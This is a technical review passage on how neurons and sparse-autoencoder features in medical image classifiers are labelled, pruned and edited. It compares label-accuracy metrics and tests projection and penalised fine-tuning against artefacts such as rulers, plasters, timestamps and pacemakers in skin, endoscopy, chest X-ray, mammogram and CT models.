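The test is meant to redden the skin, but it leaves the skin looking almost the same and mostly changes the mole, which the classifier is supposed to examine. The mole becomes lighter and redder, and every colour difference between mole and skin shrinks by 30%. The researchers' own list of melanoma signs includes "red and blue color" and "milky-red globules", so a reddened mole may legitimately look more suspicious.

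The direction of the errors also fits this explanation. The classifier has only two answers, so a drop in non-melanoma accuracy means that it is labelling more non-melanoma images as melanoma. The audit found that "red skin" neurons count towards "other". If the tint had worked mainly by activating those neurons, it should have made "other" more likely and left non-melanoma accuracy intact or improved it. Deleting neurons that favour "other" was therefore unlikely to prevent false alarms for melanoma, and could have caused more.

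Results on real photographs with red skin were closer to what the labels suggested. Pruning reduced the size of the logits, as expected after removing neurons that had been adding to the "other" score. However, all these photographs belong to the "other" class, so they cannot show whether red skin would still make the classifier miss a melanoma, which was the most concerning error suggested by the audit.

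These results do not prove that the tint missed the "red skin" neurons, because the audit reports peak relevance, and a neuron that contributes to "other" on one photograph may contribute to melanoma on another. A simple test would be to tint the skin and the lesion separately. If most of the false alarms came from tinting the lesion, the 20% drop would be weak evidence about red skin.

### Pasted rulers and plasters

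For rulers and plasters, the researchers copied the artefact from one test image A into a clean image D:

new image = D × (1 − M) + A × M

The mask M is 1 where the artefact should fully cover the clean image and 0 where the clean image should remain. To create it, they fitted a concept direction for the artefact, computed which pixels contributed to that direction, blurred the result and raised it to the power 0.6. The last step strengthens faint areas, so a pixel with a value of 0.1 ends up at 0.25 and takes a quarter of its colour from the photograph containing the artefact.

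The pasted piece may therefore include more than a ruler or a plaster. It also stays at its original position, where it can cover part of the new lesion. A classifier will make mistakes when the lesion is hidden, even if it ignores plasters. Pasting plain skin through the same mask would show how much of the drop comes from the covering alone.

The concept direction could also cause errors. Because every plaster in the test set appears on a non-melanoma image, a classifier trained to recognise plasters can partly learn to recognise non-melanoma lesions, and the mask could then include parts of the lesion. Rane and colleagues found a related fault when they used concept directions to audit their clean VGG-16, whose training images did not contain the microscope lens. The scores still assigned the lens substantial importance, while their own method put it below 1% in the last two layers.

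These problems affect all three networks, but the test favours the retrained one, which had seen many pasted artefacts during training and had learned that they do not predict the diagnosis. Its strong result shows that it can ignore overlays similar to those in its training data. The result does not show whether it would ignore a new kind of plaster photographed on a patient in another clinic.

It is also unclear how much the neuron labels contributed to the repair. They helped the researchers find images to remove, but earlier studies had already reported rulers, plasters and ink as artefacts in skin photographs, so an engineer could have pasted those onto the training images without labelling any neurons. Retraining once with only the overlays and once with only the image removal would separate their effects.

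### Where the remaining sensitivity could come from

A VGG-16 has no connections that skip layers, so any effect an artefact still has on the diagnosis after pruning must pass through the 472 neurons that remain in the penultimate layer. Those neurons respond either to the artefact itself or to something else that the artefact changes, as a tint changes the colour of a mole.

Duplicate neurons are a plausible explanation for the ruler and plaster results. Dreyer and colleagues measured redundancy in other networks as the average similarity between each neuron's exemplars and those of its closest match. They trained four networks on everyday photographs, once to separate only animals from objects and once to recognise the individual classes. All four were more redundant after the two-way task. In a VGG-13 with batch normalisation, redundancy was 83.8% for the two-way task and 78.9% for the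 individual classes.

The melanoma classifier also has a two-way task and uses batch normalisation. It was trained with a penalty on large activations, meant to make neurons more specific. In a separate comparison, a much stronger version of that penalty lowered redundancy in three of the four networks but raised it from 79.1% to 82.8% in the VGG-13 with batch normalisation. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured how many unlabelled ruler neurons the melanoma classifier contains. Dreyer and colleagues also point out that neurons with similar exemplars may have different effects on the output.

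A neuron can also respond mainly to something else and only secondarily to an artefact, like feature b in the toy melanoma classifier. If its strongest exemplars all showed lesions, its label would not mention rulers, and an engineer pruning by label would leave it in place. If many neurons each encode a small part of the ruler cue in this way, the engineer would have to remove a direction in activation space instead of a set of neurons.

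Wrong labels could have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pruning the 40 neurons shrank the logits on real photographs with red skin and plasters, which there would be no particular reason to expect if the neurons were unrelated to their labels. A control that pruned randomly chosen neurons would strengthen this argument.

Individual labels may be wrong, though. Dreyer and colleagues tested SemanticLens on ImageNet classifiers by generating pictures of each possible label and measuring how strongly the neuron responded. A score of 1 means that pictures of the chosen label activated the neuron more than those of any other label, and 0 means that they activated it least. SemanticLens averaged 0.542 with its best settings, against 0.588 for CLIP-Dissect, an older labelling method. It did especially poorly on VGG networks when it had many labels to choose from. On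 skin images, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that was labelled with the type of close-up photograph but probably responded to streaks in a nail.

An engineer could distinguish between these explanations by recording the 472 remaining neurons on each clean image and on the same image with an artefact. Restoring the clean values of the neurons that change most, as Singh and Krishna did for speckle, would show which of them cause the effect. The exemplars for those neurons would then show whether the neurons are overlooked ruler detectors, neurons with several meanings, or ordinary lesion neurons reacting to an altered lesion.

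### Verdict

On clean images, pruning matched the prediction only in that it did no measurable harm. The pruned classifier detected about six more melanomas, which is too few to count as a benefit.

The verdict on artefact sensitivity is a marginal "partly", because the pruned network reacted only slightly less to the added artefacts. Without a random control, even that small improvement may not be due to choosing neurons by their labels. The large drop under the red tint is weak evidence against the "red skin" label because the tint changed the lesions too. The drop is still a serious fault in the classifier, since a change in lighting or camera settings could shift colours in a similar way. Someone who checked only the accuracy on clean images would have concluded that pruning had repaired the model.

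## How accurate labels of medical image features are

Some of the 40 neurons pruned from the melanoma classifier may have had wrong labels, and nobody knows how many. Researchers have labelled features in models for skin photographs, chest X-rays, mammograms and body scans, and scored the labels in several ways. Most of the scores for hidden features come from one AI model grading another, and none is an error rate. All the medical models in this section are research models.

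### Tests of a label

*CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron labels, introduced tests that run generated pictures of a label through the network. If a(x) is the feature's activation on image x, the simplest score is

mean activation = (average a(x) over the generated pictures) / (highest a(x) on any real image in the dataset)

A score near 1 means that the pictures activate the feature about as strongly as its best exemplar does. However, a feature that fires on nearly everything would score well with any label. A second test therefore compares the generated pictures with random photographs:

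AUC = P(a(generated) > a(random)) + ½ P(a(generated) = a(random))

This is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, counting ties as half. Chance level is 0.5.

The correlation test needs no generator. A vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well the label fits each real image:

u(x) = σ(cos(image embedding, label embedding)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

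correlation = cov(a, u) / (sd(a) × sd(u))

Some researchers use a detection test instead. They show a judge, usually another AI model, equal numbers of images that do and do not activate the feature, and ask it to pick out the ones that fit the label. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

These tests penalise different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 chest X-rays, exactly those with fluid around a lung. Half of the 100 have the fluid on the right. Another 100 X-rays show fluid inside the lung, which the feature ignores. If activations are always 0 or 1, and the scoring model and the judge make no mistakes, three possible labels score as follows:

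| Label | Mean activation | AUC | Detection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around a lung (correct) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Fluid around the right lung (too narrow) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 75% | 0.71 |
| Fluid in or around a lung (too broad) | 0.50 | 0.745 | 99.5% | 0.70 |

The generated pictures cannot reveal that the narrow label is too narrow, because none of them shows fluid on the left. The broad label's detection score barely drops, because the 100 extra X-rays are only 1% of those that don't activate the feature, so they rarely appear in the test.

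A label that is too narrow or too broad can mislead an engineer who edits the model. If a feature labeled "ruler" fires on both rulers and ink, pruning it also removes the response to ink. If the feature fires only on black rulers, white rulers may still influence the model after the edit.

The same weaknesses appear in real networks. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took the correct label for each neuron and made it too narrow by randomly removing half of the images that carried it. Correlation fell for 99% of neurons, but the form of AUC used with generated pictures fell for only 53%. When they made labels too broad by randomly doubling the number of images that carried them, the accuracy measure behind the detection test fell for only 54% of neurons. They recommend correlation and four other measures that passed both checks.

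Those checks used correct labels for every image, so they support the formula but not the model that supplies u(x) in practice. Correlation can also favor the wrong label when two things usually appear together. If most photographs of webs contain a spider, both "web" and "spider" will correlate with a web detector.

Different tests can also favour different labelling methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who built the labelling system LINE, scored its labels for 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average AUC was 0.97, but the average correlation was only about 0.08. On two networks trained to recognise places, LINE scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect on AUC but lower on correlation. LINE picks the label whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, which gives it an advantage on any test that uses such pictures. The researchers also used an image editor to remove the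 labelled object from real photographs and measured how far the activation fell. This is a more direct test of what the neuron responds to, but it does not measure the neuron's effect on the output.

### Projecting out what exemplars share with other images

In an SAE trained on CLIP, nearly all the images that most strongly activate one unit show a spider. Several labelling methods called the unit "spider" or "garden spider", but pictures of spiders activated it only weakly. One of its top five images shows a web with no spider. Bouanani and colleagues recovered the label "spider web" with Contrastive Semantic Projection, a method they published in April 2026.

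The method pairs each exemplar x⁺ with a contrastive image x⁻. This is the image with the most similar embedding among those that activate the feature less than average. For the web unit, the contrastive images showed spiders and insects without webs. If φ(x) is an image's embedding, scaled to length one, the method computes

v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻)

With γ = 0, the formula leaves the exemplar's embedding unchanged. With γ = 1, it removes the component of that embedding in the direction of the contrastive image, just as an engineer removes a concept direction from a network's activations. The method then sums the vectors v over all pairs, giving more weight to exemplars that activate the feature more, and picks the label whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

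For example, suppose "web" and "spider" are two directions at right angles, the exemplar is 0.6 web + 0.8 spider, and the contrastive image is pure spider. Without the projection, "spider" scores higher, 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 1, the formula subtracts 0.8 spider, so "web" scores higher, 0.6 to 0. With γ = 0.5, it subtracts 0.4 spider, and "web" still scores higher, 0.6 to 0.4.

The projection can also remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Subtracting them suppressed the animal content, so the method chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

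On everyday photographs, pictures generated from the new labels activated the features 14% more strongly on average than those from SemanticLens labels. The advantage almost disappeared on the correlation test, where the new method averaged 24.2% and SemanticLens 23.3% when both chose from the same fixed list. A method called Linear Explanations did better than both, at 27.6%. It fits labels to a feature's whole range of activations, which the correlation test also measures.

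The idea of using contrastive images comes from FALCON, a labelling method from 2023. Bouanani and colleagues report that only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, because many responded to several distinct concepts. FALCON therefore goes on to label groups of neurons. The 20% figure depends on FALCON's criteria, but it suggests that a program that gives every neuron a short label will often label neurons that no short label fits.

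### Labels for 64 skin-lesion features

Bouanani and colleagues also labelled 64 SAE units in WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-image model that SemanticLens used to label the melanoma classifier. Each unit had 16 exemplars and 16 contrastive images from ISIC 2019. The fixed list of labels contained only the eight diagnoses in that dataset, and GPT-5.2 proposed more specific labels. Without an image generator for skin lesions, the team could test the labels only by correlation, using scores from DermLIP, another vision-language model for dermatology. These units are not the neurons that the SemanticLens team pruned, so the results do not apply to those neurons.

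| Labelling method | Eight diagnoses only | Plus labels written from exemplars | Plus labels written from exemplars and contrastive images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5% | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| SemanticLens | 18.3% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 1 | 12.2% | 18.1% | 21.6% |
| Contrastive projection, γ = 0.5 | 16.7% | 21.6% | 25.3% |

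Full projection did badly with the diagnoses alone because the contrastive images were too similar to the exemplars, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two sets. For a pair with that similarity, projection with γ = 1 leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28. Much of that vector can come from small differences in framing or lighting.

The best method's lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain. The method scored 25.3% (standard error 2.3 points), and CLIP-Dissect scored 22.9% (standard error 2.2 points). The lead is also uncertain because the researchers tried ten values of γ on the same 64 units, and the method's value of 0.5 was the best of them.

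Even a perfect label can have a correlation below 25%, and that figure is not the share of labels that are right. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of images, its label is exactly right, and the scoring model ranks an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time. If the model's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the correlation is only about 0.20. It would be about 0.51 for an equally good label on a feature that fires on 10% of images. The skin SAE uses 64 of its 30,000 units for each image, so an average unit is active on about one image in 470. The 64 units in the study had the highest average activations, so they probably fire more often, but a low correlation would still be unsurprising.

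The scores also do not separate detailed labels from crude ones very well. CLIP-Dissect scored 21.5% when the only candidate labels were eight diagnoses, and gained less than 1.5 points when phrases about hair or nails were added. The correlation does not show whether this is because the diagnoses describe many of these units quite well or because DermLIP cannot reliably recognise the finer details.

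The feature that probably responded to nail streaks is one of these 64 units. When GPT-5.2 was given only the exemplars to write labels from, several methods labelled the feature "trichoscopic close-up", a type of magnified photograph normally used for hair and scalp. The contrastive images were also photographs of this type, so the label could not explain what set the exemplars apart. When GPT-5.2 was given the contrastive images too, the contrastive projection chose "longitudinal nail streaks". An engineer who saw only the first label might prune the feature as a camera artefact, although it could be clinically important because a dark streak along a nail is a possible sign of melanoma.

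The contrastive images make the second label more convincing, but no dermatologist confirmed it. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts need to judge whether such labels are useful. A DermLIP score is a poor substitute for that judgement, because models trained on similar medical images and text can make the same mistakes. For example, if nail streaks appear mainly in close-ups, both the labelling model and the scoring model may confuse the two, and a wrong label would then score high.

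### Chest X-rays

Each output neuron of a disease classifier has a known meaning, because it is trained to detect one disease. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2024), in *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain*, used these known meanings to test their labelling system, MAMMI, on a network trained to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays. MAMMI takes the images in the top 7% of a neuron's activation range and compares them with 1,361 nouns from radiology reports, using MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays.

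MAMMI gave a correct label to 4 of the 14 output neurons, a hit rate of 0.29. An adapted CLIP-Dissect labelled one correctly. Vocabularies of 20,000 common English words and 80,000 general nouns gave no correct labels, so a labelling system needs medical terms to choose from. An adapted FALCON matched MAMMI's hit rate, but its F1 score, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.06 against MAMMI's 0.26. To get a label for every neuron, the researchers had to change FALCON's threshold for selecting exemplars.

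The 71% miss rate is the closest result here to an error rate, but it may overstate how many of MAMMI's labels are wrong. A synonym may count as a miss, and a list of single nouns may lack a disease with a two-word name. The test covered only 14 neurons, so the standard error is 12 percentage points. Hidden neurons matter more to an engineer who wants to prune the model, but they have no known correct labels to compare against. For these neurons, the researchers show a few examples and report no check by radiologists.

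*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) labelled the units of an SAE trained on MedCLIP. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, wrote a label for each unit from the images that activated it most, and was then tested on detection using its own labels. The SAE has 8,192 units, about 30% of which never activate. Only 21 distinct labels reached an accuracy of about 70% or more, compared with two for MedCLIP's own neurons. The best SAE label reached 82%.

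Accuracy was lower when the researchers shuffled the labels among the units, so the labels contain some information. However, the distributions looked broadly similar with and without shuffling. The 21 units were also the best of many, so luck probably raised some of their scores. A second test on new images would show by how much.

Several of the 21 labels combine a disease with its treatment. One describes a "severe right-sided pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a unit that responds only to tubes could have the same exemplars and pass the same detection test. Pruning the unit might remove a misleading cue if it responds to tubes, but could make the model miss untreated patients if it responds to the collapsed lung. Comparing X-rays of collapsed lungs with and without tubes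 would help show which one it responds to. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to assess the labels.

### Mammograms

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) involved radiologists more than the other studies did. Two radiologists helped compile 763 candidate labels, about half of them related to mammography. The system embeds mammograms and labels with Mammo-CLIP, a vision-language model for breast images. It then scores how well each label fits the images that most activate a neuron and, like MILAN, penalises labels that would fit almost any image.

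The five best labels for one neuron all contained "calcification", and all five of its top images showed these small deposits of calcium. A radiologist found benign skin calcification, cluster calcification and benign calcification in the images, but no secretory calcification. Nobody can judge the fifth label, "stable calcification", from a single image because it means the deposits have not changed over time.

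The researchers suspect that the labelling system sometimes matches only the keyword in a phrase. If so, "calcification" is a reasonable description of the neuron, but the adjective is not reliable. The adjective matters in breast screening because some types of calcification are harmless and others suggest cancer. After further training to detect suspicious calcifications, the network gained labels for harmless types, such as "eggshell calcification", and lost "amorphous calcification", which the researchers class as malignant. This might be a dangerous gap in what the network represents, or the labelling system might only have chosen different phrases with the same keyword.

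A second neuron appeared to detect breast implants. Four of its five best labels mentioned implants, including "peri-implant fluid", which a mammogram cannot show. Four of its five top images contained implants, but so did half of the 84 images in the test set. If the neuron ignored implants, at least four of its top five images would still contain them about 18% of the time. Its activations on all 84 images would provide a stronger test.

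### CT and MRI scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images to train SAEs on two large vision models, the medical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3.

They did not label a random sample of units. For each unit, they took the ten images that activated it most and calculated a selection score:

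M = C × S

C is the average overlap between the organs visible in each pair of images. S is higher when the ten images contain only a few kinds of organ. MedGemma then described the 100 units with the highest M in each model. In a separate run, it was given the same images with five descriptions, four of which belonged to other units, and ranked the descriptions.

MedGemma ranked the true description first for 70 of the 100 BiomedParse units and 83 of the 100 DINOv3 units, compared with 20 expected from guessing. These results are encouraging, but the units tested were the ones most likely to have a clear meaning. The test also reused the same images, so it cannot show whether a description predicts activation on new ones. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen units, so a general phrase about the right body part might often be enough for a description to rank first. The dataset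 covers only normal anatomy, so the scores provide no evidence about labels for tumours or fractures.

The researchers also used the labels to search for images. They gave a language model the request "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", and it picked units with matching descriptions. The program then looked for images with similar activations. The search with DINOv3 units returned abdominal CT scans, but the search with BiomedParse units returned chest images because no BiomedParse unit was specific to abdominal CT. This was a single request, the researchers call their evidence "proxy-based", and expert evaluation is still to come.

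### Do better labels lead to better edits?

None of the studies that labelled these skin, X-ray, mammogram and CT features tested whether editing a feature is more likely to succeed when its label scores higher. They scored the labels against images or disease names, but did not then prune or steer the features. The SemanticLens team pruned neurons by label in its melanoma experiment but measured label accuracy on ImageNet classifiers, so readers cannot check whether the neurons with the best labels were also the best ones to prune.

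*Mammo-FM* (2025) ranks the SAE units of a mammography model by their estimated contribution and links the top ones to image regions and sentences from radiology reports. A unit with a large contribution is worth investigating, but the sentence linked to it may still be an inaccurate description.

In the language models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied, the labels that best predicted activation were generally not the best guide to steering. If medical image models behave the same way, choosing the labels with the highest correlation could even favour features that are poor targets for editing. Researchers could test this by pruning, one at a time, features whose labels range from poor to excellent, and measuring the named cue's influence before and after each edit on pairs of images that differ only in that cue. If the label scores were useful for choosing edits, pruning a feature with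 a better label would reduce the cue's influence more.

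## Removing a named artefact direction from medical models

An engineer can remove a direction from a model's activations instead of deleting individual neurons. This could eliminate a cue that many neurons share. Such sharing may be why pruning 40 neurons left the melanoma classifier almost as sensitive to artefacts as before. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues tested the idea on medical images in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025). They inserted artefacts into the training data themselves, so they knew the right name for each one and could compare the same test images with and without it.

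| Task | Images | Inserted artefact | Artefacts already in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 25,331 photographs (ISIC 2019) | Black circle, like the view through a microscope, on 20% of melanomas | Plasters, rulers, skin-marker ink, reflections |
| Digestive tract, disease or no disease | 10,662 endoscopy images (HyperKvasir) | Timestamp on 10% of disease images | Insertion tubes, mainly in images without disease |
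| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or not | 28,878 chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Extra brightness on 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart | Pacemakers, mainly with an enlarged heart |

For each task, the researchers trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a grid of patches. They also tested a model that reads ECG traces. No clinic uses these research models. The networks learned the planted shortcuts thoroughly. When the researchers brightened every test X-ray, the ViT wrongly detected an enlarged heart in 97% of the patients without one, up from 12%.

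### Finding, naming and locating an artefact

Pahde and colleagues extend Reveal2Revise, a cycle of finding an artefact, fitting a representation of it, correcting the model and testing it again. A program searches for artefacts without needing a list of suspected artefacts. It applies relevance propagation, as in the SemanticLens audit, and groups images whose predictions relied on similar neurons. A person then looks at the unusual groups and names what their images share. One group of melanoma images contained rulers, and one group of harmless mole images contained plasters. The program can also group the neurons instead of the images, and a person then inspects the neurons' exemplars.

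Some artefacts are hard to find this way. The exemplars of neurons that respond to extra brightness look much like other X-rays, so grouping the images worked better for that artefact. When the researchers sorted the endoscopy ViT's predictions into typical patterns, they saw mostly clinically relevant features. But timestamps reduced this network's accuracy from 93% to 42%, so an engineer who relied on those patterns would have missed a serious fault.

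After a person finds some images that contain an artefact, the program fits a concept direction v for the artefact. It then gives every image the score v · a, where a is the image's activation vector. The person checks the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, and the program fits the direction again. This process found rulers and pacemakers that nobody had labelled.

Directions usually ranked the images better than the best single neuron did. One measure is average precision, which is 1 if every artefact image scores higher than every other image. For rulers in the third block of ResNet50, it was 0.92 with the direction and 0.70 with the best neuron. Pacemakers in the last block were an exception, at 0.77 with the direction and 0.95 with the neuron.

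To locate the artefact, the program traces the score v · a back to the pixels. For timestamps, the best intersection over union with the true area was 0.68. For the black circle, it never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded to the circle's edge rather than the whole dark area.

### Projection and penalised fine-tuning

Projection edits the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a − v(v · (a − z))

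Here v has length one, and z is the average activation vector of images without the artefact. Suppose an image's activation vector has a component of 5 along v, and z has a component of 1. The formula subtracts 4v, which leaves a component of 1. Setting the component to zero instead could give the later layers a value that rarely occurs with ordinary images. Projection changes no weights and needs no training.

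Projection works perfectly only if the artefact moves the activations only along v and v carries no other information. When v also carries information about the lesion, projection erases some of that too, which researchers call collateral damage. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, try to limit the damage by running the model once without the edit and projecting only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the model predicts a class linked to the artefact, that a linear classifier detects the artefact in the activations, or both.

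The alternative is to train the network a little longer with an extra term in its loss:

loss = classification loss + λ(∇f · v)²

The dot product ∇f · v is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues used to test concepts. Squaring it penalises sensitivity in either direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The classification loss trains the network to use other evidence for the diagnosis. This fine-tuning needs training images and computing time, but it can replace a bad strategy with a better one, whereas projection can only remove the bad one.

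### Accuracy before and after correction

In each cell of this table, the first number is accuracy on clean test images. The second is accuracy on the same images after the researchers inserted the artefact into all of them.

| Task and network | Uncorrected | Projection on every image | Conditional projection | Penalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 85% / 25% | 42% / 58% | 84% / 59% | 82% / 64% |
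| Skin, ResNet50 | 87% / 28% | 82% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 86% / 76% |
| Skin, ViT | 81% / 27% | 81% / 30% | 81% / 30% | 81% / 31% |
| Endoscopy, VGG16 | 97% / 67% | 78% / 88% | 97% / 89% | 96% / 95% |
| Endoscopy, ResNet50 | 97% / 62% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 92% | 97% / 96% |
| Endoscopy, ViT | 93% / 42% | 93% / 43% | 93% / 42% | 93% / 42% |
| Chest X-ray, VGG16 | 83% / 53% | 77% / 78% | 83% / 78% | 83% / 82% |
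| Chest X-ray, ResNet50 | 81% / 44% | 72% / 76% | 81% / 76% | 82% / 79% |
| Chest X-ray, ViT | 80% / 25% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 31% |

In the convolutional networks, penalised fine-tuning always did best on artefact images, beating the better form of projection by 3 to 16 points. It lowered performance on clean images by at most 3 points. The uncorrected networks had the same extra training without the penalty, so that training doesn't explain the gains. Nobody ran the corrections with an unrelated direction to check whether the gains depend on using the named one. An arbitrary direction is unlikely to produce gains of 30 points or more, but this control would still show how much any edit of this kind disturbs the network.

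Projecting every image reduced clean accuracy by 5 to 43 points in the convolutional networks. In the worst case, VGG16 on skin lesions, this meant roughly 1,090 extra mistakes on about 2,530 test photographs. Conditional projection avoided nearly all of this loss and was about as accurate on artefact images as projecting every image.

Projection also left part of the artefact behind in the same VGG16. If it had removed the black circle's whole effect on the activations, each photograph would get the same diagnosis without the circle as with it, and the two accuracies would match. They were 42% and 58%, so the circle was still changing diagnoses, apparently by offsetting some of the harm the projection had done.

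Penalised fine-tuning reduced the ViTs' measured sensitivity to the direction to 0.00 on all three tasks, but their accuracy on artefact images hardly improved, rising by at most 6 points. Because the sensitivity score uses the same direction as the penalty, a score of zero shows only that the training met its target, not that the repair worked. The artefact may still affect the output through other directions. The gradient also describes only small changes in the activations, while a real artefact can cause large ones.

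The ViT for skin lesions learned to rely less on the circle with a different correction, which penalises sensitivity to the pixels inside a mask of the artefact and uses no concept direction. With exact masks, this correction raised accuracy on images with the circle from 27% to 59% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 points. For the ViT with timestamps, accuracy rose less, from 42% to 54%. Masks cannot correct for extra brightness because it has no particular location.

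### A correct name on the wrong vector

The names of the inserted artefacts were certainly right, so wrong labels cannot explain the artefact effects that remained after correction. One possible cause is the way the direction is fitted. Suppose neuron 1 outputs the presence of a plaster plus the brightness of the skin, and neuron 2 outputs the brightness alone. Adding a plaster changes the pair by (1, 0), so that is the direction to remove. But a linear classifier detects plasters best by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels out the brightness. Its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from (1, 0). Projecting out this direction changes the plaster's effect from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Half of the plaster signal remains in neuron 1, and a plaster now also raises the output of neuron 2, as brighter skin would.

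Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this problem directional divergence. They propose a pattern-based direction instead, which for a concept that is either present or absent is simply

v ∝ (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

In the example, the brightness averages out and the formula gives (1, 0). To test this on real networks, the researchers added or removed a concept in an image and recorded how the activations changed. Pattern-based directions matched this change better than classifier weights did in every convolutional layer of VGG16, on all three of their controlled datasets. The classifier weights were better at detecting which images contained the concept, so a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for removing it.

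Averaging cancels only features unrelated to the artefact, so a plaster direction can still include features of the harmless moles that plasters usually lie next to. Bareeva and colleagues found an extreme case in EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. They fitted a pattern-based plaster direction to real photographs and compared it with the change caused by pasting a plaster into an image. The cosine similarity was −0.08, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular, even though a linear classifier could detect plasters in the same network with 96% accuracy. Fitting the direction to pairs of photographs that differed only in a pasted plaster raised the similarity to 0.45, although both fitted directions would have had the same label, "plaster".

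Even a well-fitted direction can also carry information the model needs. In the two-neuron example, projecting out (1, 0) on every clean image also erases the skin brightness that neuron 1 carries. Similarly, in a ResNet18, clean photographs with pale skin or white patches scored high along the reflection direction. Pale areas can matter for a diagnosis, so removing the direction can do harm even though "reflection" is a fair name for it.

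In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) adds that a concept's direction can differ between layers and depend on where in the image the concept appears. Adding a vector in one layer seldom has the same effect as adding a fixed vector in a later one. For example, many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. If a neuron's value rises from −3 to −2, the next layer still receives zero, but if it rises from 2 to 3, the next layer receives the full increase. The same step therefore affects images differently, and no single vector in the later layer can reproduce all of its effects.

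Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, looked for these problems in a ResNet50 trained to separate melanoma from other lesions in ISIC 2019. The ruler direction appeared to push predictions towards melanoma in one layer and away from it in a later layer. The classifiers behind the two directions were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, so accuracy gives no reason to trust one direction over the other. The researchers measured sensitivity but did not remove either direction, so it is unknown which removal would have helped.

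A concept's direction also depends on the images chosen to represent the concept's absence. For both regular and irregular blood-vessel patterns, Nicolson and colleagues used the same photographs, labelled as having no such vessels. The direction for "regular" was more similar to the one for "irregular" than to any other concept's. Because they were fitted against the same photographs, both directions probably encode the presence of vessels more than their regularity. An engineer who removed the "irregular vessels" direction might therefore delete evidence about vessels in general.

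The direction for dark borders, the black strips at the edges of some skin photographs, relied mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the photographs before fitting made the direction better at detecting borders but barely reduced this imbalance. Removing the direction might leave the model sensitive to a strip at the bottom, although nobody tested this. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting directions in several layers, comparing the directions for related concepts, and mapping which parts of the image each direction depends on.

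### Artefacts that were already in the photographs

Pahde and colleagues found and located naturally occurring artefacts such as plasters, rulers, tubes and pacemakers, but they report accuracy before and after correction only for the inserted artefacts. Two of the earlier studies did correct ISIC 2019 models for naturally occurring artefacts.

*Navigating Neural Space* tested penalised fine-tuning on photographs with plasters pasted in from other photographs. In VGG16, the share of relevance on the plaster dropped from 51% to 31% with a pattern-based direction, but only to 46% with the usual classifier weights. With the pattern-based direction, accuracy on photographs with pasted plasters, a stronger test than relevance, stayed at 79% in ResNet18 and fell from 82% to 79% in EfficientNet-B0. The plasters had lowered accuracy in these two networks by only about 5 points before fine-tuning,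 so there was little to recover.

Bareeva and colleagues used projection to remove the directions for plasters, skin-marker ink and reflections together. The conditional version in this table applies the projection only when the model predicts a class linked to the artefact and a classifier also detects the artefact.

| Network and photographs | Uncorrected | Projection on every image | Conditional projection |
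|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ResNet18, natural artefacts | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| VGG16, natural artefacts | 78.6% | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3% | 51.5% | 84.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, natural artefacts | 83.9% | 60.7% | 58.9% |

The percentages for natural artefacts are consistent with a set of only 56 photographs. If that is the size, VGG16 gained three correct diagnoses, which could be luck, and EfficientNet-B0 lost 14. EfficientNet-B0 may have become less accurate because it stopped treating natural plasters as a sign of a harmless mole, which they usually are. The edit could also have damaged information about the lesion. Accuracy on these photographs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

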